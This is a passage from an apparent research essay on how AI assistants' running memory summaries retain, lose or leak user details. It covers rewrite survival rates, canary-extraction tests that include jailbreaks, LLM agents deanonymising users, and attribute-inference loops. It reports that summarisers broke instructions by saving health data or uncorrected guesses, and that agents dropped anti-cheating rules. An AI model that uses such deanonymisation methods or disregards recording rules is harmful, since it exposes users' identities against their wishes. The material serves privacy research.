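The bound applies to a single summary, so someone who sees several versions can learn up to the sum of their bounds. If the assistant rewrites the pharmacist's summary after each of the sixty sessions, the versions total 30,000 tokens, a quarter the length of the whole conversation. In ordinary English, they could hold up to 135,000 bits, compared with 2,250 for one version. The real figure would be much lower because most lines would repeat from one version to the next.

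But the differences between versions can be revealing. If the summariser drops the son's illness in session 30, anyone with an earlier version can still read about it. And if a line about a divorce first appears after session 14, the pharmacist probably mentioned it in that session.

Some services keep such a history. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that every change to a memory in its memory store for agents creates a permanent version, so developers can audit or restore what the agent wrote. According to *Versions de mémoire*, an Anthropic reference page for developers, these versions remain after someone deletes the memory, normally for at least a set retention period, and only redaction can alter them. OpenAI also offers version history for ChatGPT's saved memories on some plans and platforms. A model that reads only the latest version is still subject to the bound for a single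 summary, but a person with access to the full history can learn more.

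## Which details survive repeated summarising

A 500-token summary has room for the pharmacist's job, town and son's illness, but each detail must also be kept in every rewrite up to session 60.

### The arithmetic of survival

A detail survives a rewrite if someone who reads only the new summary could still learn it, even from different wording. Suppose every rewrite keeps the detail with probability p, regardless of what happened in earlier rewrites. Its chance of surviving n rewrites is then

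pⁿ

If a detail has a 90 percent chance of surviving each rewrite, it has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten. If the chance per rewrite is 99 percent, the chance of surviving ten is 90 percent. The pharmacist's details go through 57 rewrites.

| Chance of surviving one rewrite | After 10 rewrites | After 57 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.2% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 56% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 94% |

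A summariser that keeps nine details in ten at each rewrite will almost certainly have lost the son's illness by session 60, while one that keeps 999 in 1,000 will almost certainly still have it. A designer who relies on rewriting to enforce a cap would therefore need to know p, the share of details kept at each rewrite, very precisely.

Experiments confirm that losses build up with repeated summarising. Colaco and Lahjouji had a model read a long document in chunks, with twelve facts spread through it, and compact its memory at intervals. When each summary overwrote the previous memory, the model recalled between 33 and 56 percent of the facts, and it did worst when it compacted most often. When it could look up the discarded text, it recalled about 95 percent, however often it compacted.

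Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test over 50 chat sessions in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*. By the end, a summary that GPT-4o-mini kept rewriting had lost 88 percent of the planted facts. The loss was 56 percent with GPT-6 Luna, 60 percent with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 22 percent with the older Claude Haiku 4.5. If every fact had entered in the first session, p, the chance that a fact survives one rewrite, would be about 0.96 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.995 for Haiku 4.5. Many facts came later and went through fewer rewrites, so the true rates must be lower.

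### Why the odds change from one rewrite to the next

The formula assumes that p stays the same and that each rewrite is independent of the others. Neither assumption holds in practice, so its estimates can be too high or too low.

Some details are easier to keep than others. Suppose half the details in a summary have a 0.99 chance of surviving each rewrite and the other half have a 0.5 chance. After ten rewrites, 45 percent of the details would remain, because the fragile ones disappear early and the rest are rarely lost. If every detail had the average chance of 0.745, only 5 percent would remain.

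*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model's context was repeatedly compressed, most of the loss came in the first round, and details that survived it tended to last. The researchers generated ten long conversations about software projects and prepared 1,146 questions about them. In each round, they compressed the context to a sixth of its length, added about 60,000 tokens of new conversation and asked the questions again. The model answered 90 percent correctly with the original conversation in view and 12 percent with no context at all. It answered 43 percent correctly after one round and 37 percent after three. If the later rounds had caused as much loss as the first, the score would have fallen to about 17 percent. The new conversation may also have distracted the model and contributed to the drop.

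*Facts as First-Class Objects*, by Zahn and Chana (2026), reports a different pattern for project constraints. Zahn and Chana stated 20 unusual decisions, such as a ban on a popular database, once each in an 88-turn conversation. Of these, 91 percent remained after one round of summarising, 62 percent after two and 46 percent after three. The first round removed the smallest share, perhaps because the text had shrunk only ninefold by then, compared with 31-fold by the end. So p can fall as space gets tighter.

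A detail can also be less likely to survive because it looks old. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reproduces the prompts that the agent software OpenClaw uses for compaction. They include an instruction to "prune stale, duplicate, or superseded details" from the previous summary. An illness that nobody has mentioned for 50 sessions might count as stale. But the prompts also include an instruction to preserve who stated which facts and preferences, which would favour keeping it.

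Details can also survive or disappear together. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent read ten invented facts in a file that the researchers then deleted. When the agent had no separate memory store, 106 of its later summaries contained none of the facts and two contained all ten. Those two came after one of the agent's searches happened to bring the facts back into its context, and one more rewrite removed them again.

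This matters for the pharmacist because the job, the town and the illness could all be in one line. If p is 0.99, the chance that all three details reach session 60 is 18 percent if they survive independently and 56 percent if they are always kept or dropped together. Every time the pharmacist or the assistant mentions the illness again, the count of rewrites starts over.

An operator can unintentionally change p by switching to a new model. At session 30, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that wrote the summaries and compared the result with runs that kept the same model. In two of the four cases, the switch caused the loss of a further 22 to 24 percent of stored facts. In the other two, slightly more facts survived than without the switch.

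A detail may also stay in the summary but change in meaning. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tracked stored memories through repeated rewriting and found growing errors about when events happened and whether they were planned, uncertain or real. In one example, a woman's future plan to found an academy became a statement that she was already building it. Similarly, "the son is having tests for a rare illness" could become "the son has a rare illness", a false record that might still identify the right family.

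Newer models still lose details. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They then had twelve recent models compress the agent's history to a tenth of its length partway through each task. The agent finished 57 percent of the tasks on average, and 69 percent with Claude Opus 5, the best summariser. It was allowed no more steps than the original run had needed, so it could not recover lost information by repeating work. Some failures occurred because summaries left out information, and others because they presented tentative findings as settled.

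### Random secrets and ordinary facts

None of these experiments separates the details that identify someone from the details that make an assistant useful. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer by measuring both how often an assistant correctly answered questions about its user and how often it gave away a planted secret.

The researchers used 500 chat histories from LongMemEval, a test in which the answers depend on what a user said in earlier sessions. In each history they planted three canaries, which are made-up secrets whose later appearance proves that the system retained them. Each was a random code that the user described as a private session token, in a message unrelated to the test question.

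The system stored each history in one of three forms:

- the user's messages, word for word
- the key personal facts from each session
- a one-sentence summary of each session

For every question, it retrieved one, three or six of the stored entries and gave them to the model. The researchers asked the test questions and also tried to extract the canaries with direct requests, indirect requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They counted a canary as recovered only if the model reproduced it exactly.

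The full experiment used Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4o-mini. One repeat used Llama 3.1 8B on 100 of the histories, and another used Gemma on 50 histories from the LoCoMo test. The results below are averages over the three retrieval settings.

| | Word for word | Key facts | One sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers about the user** | | | |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
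| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Gemma on LoCoMo | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| **Canaries recovered** | | | |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Gemma on LoCoMo | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Key-fact summaries cut the recovery of canaries by about 60 percent on both main models, while correct answers fell by only five percentage points. Chen and colleagues present this as good for privacy. That is true for passwords and access codes, since a designer can remove most of them from memory with little loss of usefulness. One-sentence summaries removed nearly all canaries with GPT-4o-mini but few more with Gemma, so the effect of an instruction depends on the model.

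The same results are discouraging for anyone who wants to limit what the system knows about its user. With key-fact summaries, the two main models kept more than 90 percent of their original score on questions about the user, even though the summariser discarded random codes.

Each canary was one of about 5.6 billion possible codes, so it carried about 32 bits of information, just under the 33 needed to single out one person in the world. The pharmacist's town and job together carry about 31 bits, which makes them almost as revealing by that measure. But unlike the canary, which is a meaningless string, the town and job are the kind of facts that a summary of key personal facts is meant to record. A high drop rate for canaries is therefore weak evidence that a summary would no longer identify the user.

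A stricter scoring method supports this reading. The researchers broke each correct answer into two or three facts and marked whether each fact needed exact wording or could be paraphrased. For facts that could be paraphrased, Gemma's score barely fell, from 0.44 with the full messages to 0.43 with summaries. For facts that needed exact wording, it fell from 0.40 to 0.37 with key facts and to 0.32 with one-sentence summaries. The drop was larger for exact details, but still far smaller than for the canaries, perhaps because a date or a product name, unlike a stray code, has an obvious use in later conversation. A summariser might well keep a phone number, which is also a string of digits, if the user asked for a call back.

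The headline figure of a five-point drop in correct answers is uncertain. On the 100 histories that all three models shared, each model lost 11 to 12 points with key-fact summaries. That smaller sample had a higher proportion of questions about users and their preferences, so these summaries may reduce accuracy somewhat more on personal questions than on others.

With full messages, retrieving more entries also raised the share of canaries that Gemma output, from 47 percent with one entry to 90 percent with six. With summaries, the rate hardly changed, because most of the canaries were no longer in storage. But on LoCoMo, where a history has 19 to 32 sessions, recovery from key facts rose from 20 to 34 percent as the system retrieved more entries. A separate deletion test in the same paper showed that a canary that gets into a summary can remain there after the operator deletes the original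 message.

The experiment's biggest limitation as evidence about running summaries is that the system summarised each session only once, so it measured which facts get into the notes but not how long they stay there. If each later rewrite also kept about 91 percent of ordinary facts, about 39 percent would remain after ten rewrites. The results of Dennis and colleagues suggest that facts which survive the first summary are lost more slowly than that, but nobody has repeated this experiment with a summary that the model rewrites dozens of times.

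### Task rules and personal facts

Salle and colleagues' experiments with coding agents seem to point the other way, because some of the most important information disappeared first. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from scratch without seeing its source code. The first message it receives contains three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program or use the internet, and it must submit an original implementation. After a compaction, the agent can see these rules only if its summary repeats them.

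On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary and GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, while Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 and never lost all three. The GPT models also compacted much more often, so they count for more in the later averages, which may explain part of the rise.

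Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real sessions between programmers and a coding agent, in which users had given 269 specific instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81 percent of them. It dropped 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. When a second, stricter model graded the same summaries, the overall loss was 24.5 percent instead of 19, but the broad pattern was the same.

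The summarising prompt in the ProgramBench runs included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, so the lack of such a request can't explain the losses there. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. An agent can keep programming without knowing that it must not use the internet, but it may then break that rule.

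Personal facts are not necessarily as fragile as rules about how to work, because such a rule is a side condition in a coding task, whereas facts about the user are often the subject of a chat. If summarisers keep what helps continue the task, an assistant helping the pharmacist plan hospital visits would probably record the son's illness.

Dennis and colleagues offer some evidence that lasting facts about a user survive comparatively well. After three rounds of compaction, the model answered 62 percent of questions about the user's standing preferences, 36 percent about lessons from past errors and 31.5 percent about project details. The model could guess 32 percent of the preference answers with no context. After allowing for guesses, it retained about half of what it originally knew about preferences, compared with less than a third for project details.

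This seems to conflict with Salle and colleagues' result, because many of those preferences were also instructions about how to work, such as running tests before declaring a change finished. Dennis and colleagues describe such preferences as abstract and recurrent. Repetition may well explain the difference. A user who corrects the agent every few days gives the summariser many chances to record the preference, while the ProgramBench rules appear only once.

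Salle and colleagues' result raises a problem for users who try to limit an assistant's memory themselves. Suppose the pharmacist mentions the illness and then asks the assistant never to bring it up. Summarisers tend to keep facts about the user, such as the illness, but often drop rules about what not to do, such as the request. A later summary could therefore contain the illness without the request. None of these studies tested that case.

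### Training a summariser to keep more

Most of the summarisers described so far are general-purpose models following a prompt. Developers can also train a model specifically to summarise, and what the training rewards will affect which details survive. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, trained a small model of this kind with 2 billion parameters. The training repeats these steps:

1. The summariser reads old conversation history that is about to leave the window and writes a summary of it.
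2. The software divides the history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them.
3. A second model, which does not change during training, tries to reconstruct the hidden blocks from the summary and the text that is still visible.
4. A third model judges how much of each hidden block the reconstruction recovered, and how much of the reconstruction is correct.
5. The training adjusts the summariser so that summaries with higher rewards become more likely.

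The reward for a summary S is

R(S) = Q(S) − λ|S| / Lₘₐₓ

Q is the average reconstruction quality across the hidden blocks. |S| is the summary's length, Lₘₐₓ is the maximum length, and λ sets the penalty for length. Zhang and colleagues got the best results with λ at 0.1.

This reward favours details that the second model can't guess from the surrounding text. If a hidden block contains a polite reply about a holiday rota, the model can probably produce something similar. It can't guess the name of a rare illness, so that name is worth including. Suppose the maximum length is 1,000 tokens and a 16-token line about the pharmacist improves the recovery of one hidden block in ten by 5 percentage points. The line adds 0.005 to the reward, and its length subtracts only 0.0016. Unusual facts are also the ones that help identify someone, but the formula has no term for privacy. By itself, it would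 also reward keeping a random canary, although nobody has tested SumOne on that.

The prompt adds to this pressure with a heading for a user profile and an instruction to preserve exact names, dates and numbers. Summaries from the trained model led to correct answers on 47 percent of LongMemEval questions, compared with 43 percent before training and 77 percent with the full history, so training improved memory of a user only modestly. Zhang and colleagues trained the model almost entirely on web searches and programming work, which contain few personal details. Training on ordinary chats might have a larger effect.

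### What ChatGPT chose to write down

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 80 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and Europe, who had requested their records under data protection law and donated them. The records of 65 users contained a total of 2,050 saved memories, from conversations containing nearly 23,000 user messages. These memories are separate notes, not a running summary, so they show which details a deployed system initially saves but not which would survive repeated rewriting.

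Users had explicitly asked for only 4 percent of the memories, and ChatGPT created the other 96 percent on its own initiative. Dash and colleagues found that 28 percent contained personal data as European law defines it. In an overlapping count, 7 percent contained data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not remember sensitive information unless a user asked. These percentages are approximate because the researchers used GPT-4o to classify the memories, and it agreed with human annotators in 74 percent of the cases they checked.

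Fifty-two percent of the memories described the user's state of mind. Of these, 73 percent concerned wishes, preferences or goals, 16 percent intentions and 14 percent emotions. ChatGPT thus tended to record what would still be true of a person months later rather than how they felt that day. This kind of selection would keep the pharmacist's job and the son's illness but leave out the birthday cake. It makes sense for an assistant meant to stay useful over many conversations.

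A model judged 77 percent of the notes to be direct statements or paraphrases of the user's own words and another 14 percent to be logical inferences. The remaining 9 percent had weak support or none. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved a note that the user likes Nirvana, which the user had never said.

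## Identifying a user from a summary without names

A summariser can leave out a pharmacist's name and still record their job, their town and their son's illness. Whether those details identify the pharmacist depends on how many other people they fit and on what the summary's reader knows or can look up.

### Kinds of identifying detail

A direct identifier is a detail that names or singles out a person by itself, such as a full name or phone number. A quasi-identifier, such as town, job or age, is a detail that many people share but that singles out one person when combined with other details. A cue is a remark that makes some values of a personal attribute much more likely without stating the attribute. For example, a question about sleeping after a night shift is a cue that the user works in a hospital, a factory or somewhere else that never closes.

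Deleting names and numbers removes only the direct identifiers. Someone who reads the rest may still be able to do three things:

- name the person the summary describes
- recognise the same person again in another summary or chat, without knowing who it is
- infer attributes that the user never stated, such as income or marital status

Inferring facts about a user, working out who they are, and recognising them when they return are each possible without the others. An assistant might correctly infer that a user is a divorced teacher in her fifties but have no way to find out which one. A company might recognise a returning customer from a hobby and a turn of phrase but know nothing else about them.

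### Counting the people who fit

Suppose this time that the pharmacist's town of 9,000 has six hospital pharmacists and only one of them has a son with the illness.

| What the summary contains | People who fit |
|---|---|
| Town | 9,000 |
| Town and job | 6 |
| Town, job and son's illness | 1 |

None of the three details is a direct identifier, but only one person matches all three. This is the same calculation as the 33-bit one, counting people instead of bits.

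Making one detail vaguer may not help. If the summary gives only the county, which has 200,000 residents and the same proportion of hospital pharmacists, about 133 people fit the place and the job. But the illness is rare, so probably none of the other 132 has a son with it, and the summary still fits only one person. Replacing the name of the illness with "a sick child" would hide the user better, because several of the pharmacists may have had a sick child that year.

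*Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) turns this kind of count into a score between 0 and 1. It counts the possible values of a single attribute, but the same formula works for people:

(log A₀ − log A) / (log A₀ − log A₁)

A₀ is the number of possibilities before the disclosure, A is the number after it, and A₁ is the number left once the private fact is fully known. If the count starts at the world's 8.2 billion people and ends at one, disclosing the town gives a score of 0.60, and adding the job raises it to 0.92.

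The best-known result of this kind is from 2000. According to Wen and Li's *AgentDoxx* (2026), Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, gender and date of birth are enough to single out about 87 percent of people in the United States. In 2006 Philippe Golle repeated the calculation with figures from the 2000 census and got 63 percent.

The share is so high because eighty years of birth dates and two genders give 58,400 combinations. If the 9,000 people in the pharmacist's town were spread evenly over them, about 86 percent would have a combination that nobody else in town had. An assistant may never learn a user's date of birth, but knowing that the user has an unusual job and a sick child can narrow the possibilities just as far.

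### Finding the name

A summary can single out the pharmacist without revealing their name, as ITIF objected in its commentary. Another pharmacist at the hospital could immediately name them from the summary, but a stranger might need a staff page and a local news story about a fundraiser for the boy. Finding such sources used to take hours of skilled work, which protected most people.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could identify people from profiles without names. They used 338 Hacker News users whose accounts linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the correct identities were known. A language model summarised each user's posts into a profile and removed names, account names and other unique identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to name the person, which cost $1 to $4 per profile. It named 226 users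 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest.

Those profiles resemble what a running summary would contain, since the agent received a model's description of the person rather than the person's own words. But Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link a forum account to their professional page are easier to find than most.

Ordinary search histories can also be enough to identify someone. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used search logs that AOL released in 2006 with numbers in place of names. They removed histories in which users had plainly identified themselves, and picked 40 in which the same places, jobs or interests kept recurring. An agent with web access named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public records. In one case it combined searches about a specialised profession, local institutions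 and certain kinds of venue, which each fitted many people but together fitted only one.

Wen and Li ran a larger test with 822 invented interviews, each based on public facts about a real person who had taken questions on Reddit. The five best set-ups identified 47 to 48 percent of these people. Three models that could not search still identified 15 to 28 percent from what they had learned in training.

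The researchers then took a sample of interviews that models had identified and masked the names of people, places and organisations. Of these, 85 percent were still identified by at least one of several models, so a single model would do worse. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones worked better, halving the average success rate, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. A detail garbled over dozens of rewrites may therefore still help to identify the pharmacist.

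The people in all these experiments had left traces online. An agent would find it much harder to name a pharmacist who appears on no public web page, but the lack of online traces would make no difference to a neighbour reading the summary.

Models can also recognise people by how they write. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text with no search tools and no list of suspects. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55 percent of about 15,000 anonymous, never-public peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, and the username behind 31 percent of recent Reddit comments. Its success depended on how much of the person's writing it had probably seen in training. It was right 69 percent of the time for users with more than 500 posts in a forum over the past year, but only 2 percent of the time for those with none.

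A user is easier to identify from the writing in a stored transcript than from a summary. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5's success rate at identifying authors fell when another model rewrote the texts to disguise the author's style, from 17 to 10 percent on Reddit comments and from about 41 to 15 percent on a separate set of private peer reviews. A summariser changes the text more, because it uses its own wording and discards most of what the user wrote. Desai and colleagues did not test summaries, but anyone identifying a user from one would probably rely mostly on its content.

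### Recognising the same person

Suppose the pharmacist closes the account, opens a new one under another name, and mentions the son's illness again. An operator that has kept the old summary can tell that both accounts belong to the same person, and everything in that summary then applies to the new account.

Lermen and colleagues tested this with Reddit users. They split each user's comments into an earlier and a later part, a year apart, and had a model reduce each part to a list of the most important details. Their system then tried to match 5,000 of the earlier lists to the right ones among 10,000 later lists. When they tuned it so that 99 percent of its matches were right, it still matched a third of the users. The lists came from many comments per person, so the pharmacist's 500-token summary may contain less information to match.

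Some services hide a user's identity by passing messages to the AI company without the account name or internet address. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) used real chats between people and AI systems to test whether the company could link such messages to older chats from known accounts, using only what the user had typed. They set the matching system so that it wrongly matched at least one chat for no more than 10 percent of people who had no known account.

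At that setting, it correctly linked at least one chat for 50 to 75 percent of coding-agent users and for up to 10 percent of general chatbot users. Tools that rewrote the messages or replaced identifying details with placeholders made almost no difference. The coding result comes from only about 30 people, and programmers tend to return to the same project, which probably makes them easier to recognise. A pharmacist who keeps coming back to drug shortages and one rare illness may resemble the programmers more than the average chatbot user does.

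### Inferring what the user never said

Research on attribute inference by language models largely began with *Beyond Memorization* (2024), by Robin Staab and three colleagues. As Lermen and colleagues describe it, models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary online text with high accuracy. They used the same signals a skilled investigator would notice, but at much lower cost. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, distinguish this kind of inference, which can produce facts the person never made public, from using an AI system to collect facts about someone that are already public but scattered.

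A correct guess doesn't prove that the text gave anything away. *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026) reports a case in which software had removed the cues to patients' sex from medical exam questions. The model used to infer their sex defaulted to "male", and the scoring counted this as a leak whenever the patient was male. Any figure for attribute inference therefore needs to be compared with the result of guessing without the text.

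### Eighty sessions with simulated users

Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, measured how much session summaries reveal about a user over time. They took 300 people from US census survey records and had Claude Sonnet 5 play each of them. Each simulated user had 24 attributes, including age, sex, area, place of birth, income, occupation, marital status, disability and health insurance. Each made 80 requests to an assistant, one per session. Four models played the assistant: GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4-Flash.

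In both the memory and no-memory conditions, the assistant's model wrote a short summary after each session and added it to a record. The assistant read all the earlier summaries before replying in the memory condition, but none of them in the no-memory condition.

After every fifth session, the same model read the whole record and guessed all 24 attributes from lists of possible values. It could answer "undetermined", which counted as wrong. The score, which Kaneko and colleagues call leakage, is

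Leakage = average over users of Σ wₐ · [guess for attribute a is correct]

The bracket equals 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The weights wₐ add up to 1 and are smaller for attributes that overlap with others, such as personal and household income.

In an appendix, the researchers report repeating the experiment with a different model, Mistral Small 4, playing the users, and trying other kinds of memory. The table shows leakage after session 80.

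| | Record written but not read | Record written and read |
|---|---|---|
| **Main experiment** | | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 55% | 60% |
| **Mistral plays the users, summaries added one by one** | | |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 58% | 66% |
| **Mistral plays the users, Mem0 updates facts in place** | | |
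| Qwen3.8-27B | 48% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 53% | 63% |
| **Always guessing the commonest value (rough minimum)** | 24% | 24% |

Kaneko and colleagues show the score for always guessing the most common value as a dashed line on their charts, but don't state the number. The 24 percent in the table is a minimum calculated from the number of possible values, assuming that every value is equally common and every attribute has the same weight. Some values were certainly more common than others, so the true score is probably higher, and lucky guesses could account for a good part of the 51 and 58 percent. But the baseline is the same for both columns, so it can't explain the difference between them.

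An assistant that wrote no summaries would leave only that baseline. Most of what the summaries reveal beyond it is exposed whether or not the assistant reads them. If a user turned off the assistant's use of memory but the operator kept writing summaries, the user would therefore avoid only the smaller part of the exposure.

The gap is about the same for summaries that the system only adds to and for a version of Mem0 that still overwrote and deleted old facts. This makes it more likely that a rewritten summary would show a similar gap, although nobody has tested one of 500 tokens. When the assistant fetched only the five most relevant summaries for each message, the gap shrank to six points with Qwen and three with DeepSeek.

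An operator that keeps old summaries may also be able to learn more from them each time a better model comes out. When Gemini 3.1 Pro read the summaries from the main experiment, average leakage rose from 59 to 66 percent with memory and from 53 to 59 percent without it.

### How remembered guesses become recorded facts

The assistant's memory changes what users go on to say. Kaneko and colleagues trace the extra leakage to a loop:

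1. The user makes a remark, and the summary records an attribute or a cue to one.
2. In a later session, the assistant's reply takes that attribute for granted.
3. The user confirms it or lets it pass.
4. The next summary records it again, often more definitely.

Suppose the pharmacist asks how to sleep after night shifts, and the summary mentions the question. Weeks later, the pharmacist asks for quick dinner recipes, and the assistant suggests meals that will keep "in the hospital fridge". The guess is correct, and the pharmacist, who just wants recipes, has no reason to discuss it. The next summary may then state that the user works in a hospital, though the pharmacist never said so in either session.

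In the main experiment, 38 percent of replies from assistants with memory contained an attribute that the assistant could only have known from an earlier session. Users confirmed 28 percent of the assistant's assumptions, corrected 5 percent, and let most of the others pass. The summariser had instructions to record only what the user had said, but it sometimes also recorded the assistant's uncorrected assumptions.

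The timing supports this explanation. Users stated attributes equally often in both conditions during the first session, when the memory was still empty, and in the opening message of later sessions, before the assistant had replied. After the assistant's first reply, 18.5 percent of user messages stated an attribute outright when the assistant had memory, compared with 12.1 percent when it had none. Most of the additional statements concerned attributes that the user had already hinted at.

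To test whether the loop reinforces itself, the researchers continued the conversations from session 40 for ten more sessions and edited the assistant's replies to remove every mention of a random group of attributes. Users then stated 37 per 1,000 of these attributes for the first time, compared with 58 per 1,000 of the attributes left unedited. The reduction was 2.3 times what the researchers would have expected if each mention affected only the user's next message, so a mention must also have made later mentions more likely. Because the loop runs through the assistant's replies, one remedy that Kaneko and colleagues compare is an instruction about what those replies may assume.

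Wrong guesses can persist in the same way. Only 3 percent of replies carried forward a wrong value. Users corrected 31 percent of those values, but 45 percent went into the next summary uncorrected, and the model repeated 33 percent when it next guessed the user's attributes.

### What a refusal gives away

A user might try to stop the loop by declining to discuss the subject. Kaneko and colleagues studied this in runs where simulated users had instructions not to state or confirm any of their attributes, and software rejected messages that did. The users still sometimes declined to discuss an attribute the assistant had mentioned, more often when the truth was sensitive. For example, users without health insurance declined 21 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for those with it.

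The model's next guess then shifted towards the sensitive answer. The table compares how often that guess was right when the user had refused and when they had not.

| Sensitive answer | Users for whom it is true | Users for whom it is false |
|---|---|---|
| No health insurance | 27% → 41% | 90% → 71% |
| Not a citizen | 23% → 39% | 94% → 80% |
| Has a disability | 29% → 38% | 86% → 74% |
| Unemployed | 24% → 31% | 91% → 83% |
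| Low income | 33% → 37% | 75% → 68% |

So refusing to discuss a topic made the guess more accurate for people with something to hide and less accurate for everyone else. Users who declined to talk about insurance, for example, were more likely to be labeled uninsured, whether or not they had insurance. A summary that notes only that the pharmacist "prefers not to discuss family health" would provide the same kind of cue.

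The researchers did not randomly assign refusals, so other differences between those conversations may explain part of the shift. The refusals also depended on what Claude Sonnet 5 treats as sensitive, which may differ from what real people consider sensitive.

### Eight real people

Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight human participants. Each had 30 sessions with DeepSeek V4-Flash about their own lives, and the researchers switched the assistant's access to memory on or off every five sessions. They told participants not to state any of eight attributes: age, sex, home state, place of birth, income, education, occupation and marital status.

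By the end, the model had correctly inferred three to six of the eight attributes for every participant. For seven participants, these included at least one attribute they did not remember stating. Across the group, the model first got 31 attributes right during sessions with memory and 7 during sessions without. This number was higher in the sessions with memory for every participant.

The participants also reacted to the assistant's assumptions much as the simulated users had, letting 80 percent of the assumptions pass. With memory on, they confirmed 11 percent. Simulated users under similar rules confirmed 2 percent, but the software blocked most of their confirmations. With eight participants, the study suggests that the effect is real but can't measure its size.

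The simulation probably overstates some results. The model that wrote the users' requests could see all 24 attributes and had to write requests each user would plausibly make, so they may contain more hints than real ones, which could raise leakage in both conditions. The researchers also chose the 300 profiles to cover rare values, so the profiles are not typical of the population. But 80 sessions is a short history for someone who uses an assistant every day, and the gap between the two conditions generally grew over time.

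The experiment did not test whether anyone could name the users. It measured leakage one attribute at a time, but finding a person requires getting several attributes right together. If each guess is right 60 percent of the time and the errors are independent, guesses at a user's town, job and family situation are all correct only 22 percent of the time, and one mistake directs the search to the wrong group of people. A summary that states the town, job and illness is far more useful for naming the pharmacist than one from which a model has to guess those details.

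## What a summariser can be made to leave out

A retention constraint is any rule or mechanism meant to stop a summariser from keeping certain information. To keep the town, the job and the illness out of the pharmacist's summary, a designer could instruct the summariser to omit them, check or rewrite each summary before storing it, replace free text with a form that has preset answers, or add random noise to what the system stores. Each method gives a stronger guarantee than the one before it, but usually makes the memory less useful.

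### Instructions

The easiest constraint to add is a line in the summariser's prompt, such as "do not record health information or anything that could identify the user". It can cover any subject the designer can describe. But it doesn't guarantee that the summary will leave that subject out, because the model still receives the private details and has to determine which of them the instruction covers.

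Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2024), in *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, tested such instructions on hospital records and refugee court cases. The documents were already anonymous, so the researchers first had GPT-4o add invented names, ages, places and dates. They then asked models for summaries that revealed no personal details. Two doctors summarised 74 of the hospital records under the same rule. The table shows how often each kind of detail reappeared in the summaries of those records.

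| | Gender | Location | Name | Date | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 16% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Gender leaked most often, mainly through pronouns, and even the doctors sometimes wrote "she". These models are old, so the exact rates matter less than how they failed. In one case, DeepSeek-Chat removed the personal details and then added a list of what it had removed, including a first name and an age of 94.

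Another of its summaries described the patient as a retired engineer who lived with a spouse, and gave both parents' illnesses. The people checking the summaries disagreed about whether family details like these count as a leak. One thought the parents' illnesses could make the patient easier to identify. "Hospital pharmacist; son has a rare illness" is the same kind of description, so a summariser could keep that line under a reasonable reading of the instruction.

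Newer models also break instructions about what to record. Kaneko and colleagues' summarisers did so by recording the assistant's own assumptions about users. In a sample of the conversations with memory, roughly one in eight personal attributes in the summaries came only from such an assumption. The share rose to about one in four when the simulated users avoided stating their attributes. In those conversations, the summariser had fewer real statements to record and recorded some of the assistant's guesses instead.

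*AdaMem* (2026) describes a memory system that uses feedback from a user to learn a written policy about what to record. The policy improved, but the model still rejected only about a fifth of the distracting details the researchers meant it to leave out. Those details were irrelevant rather than private, and a model might be more careful with a diagnosis than with trivia. Even so, Dash and colleagues found health details among ChatGPT's saved memories, despite OpenAI's policy against saving them unless the user asks.

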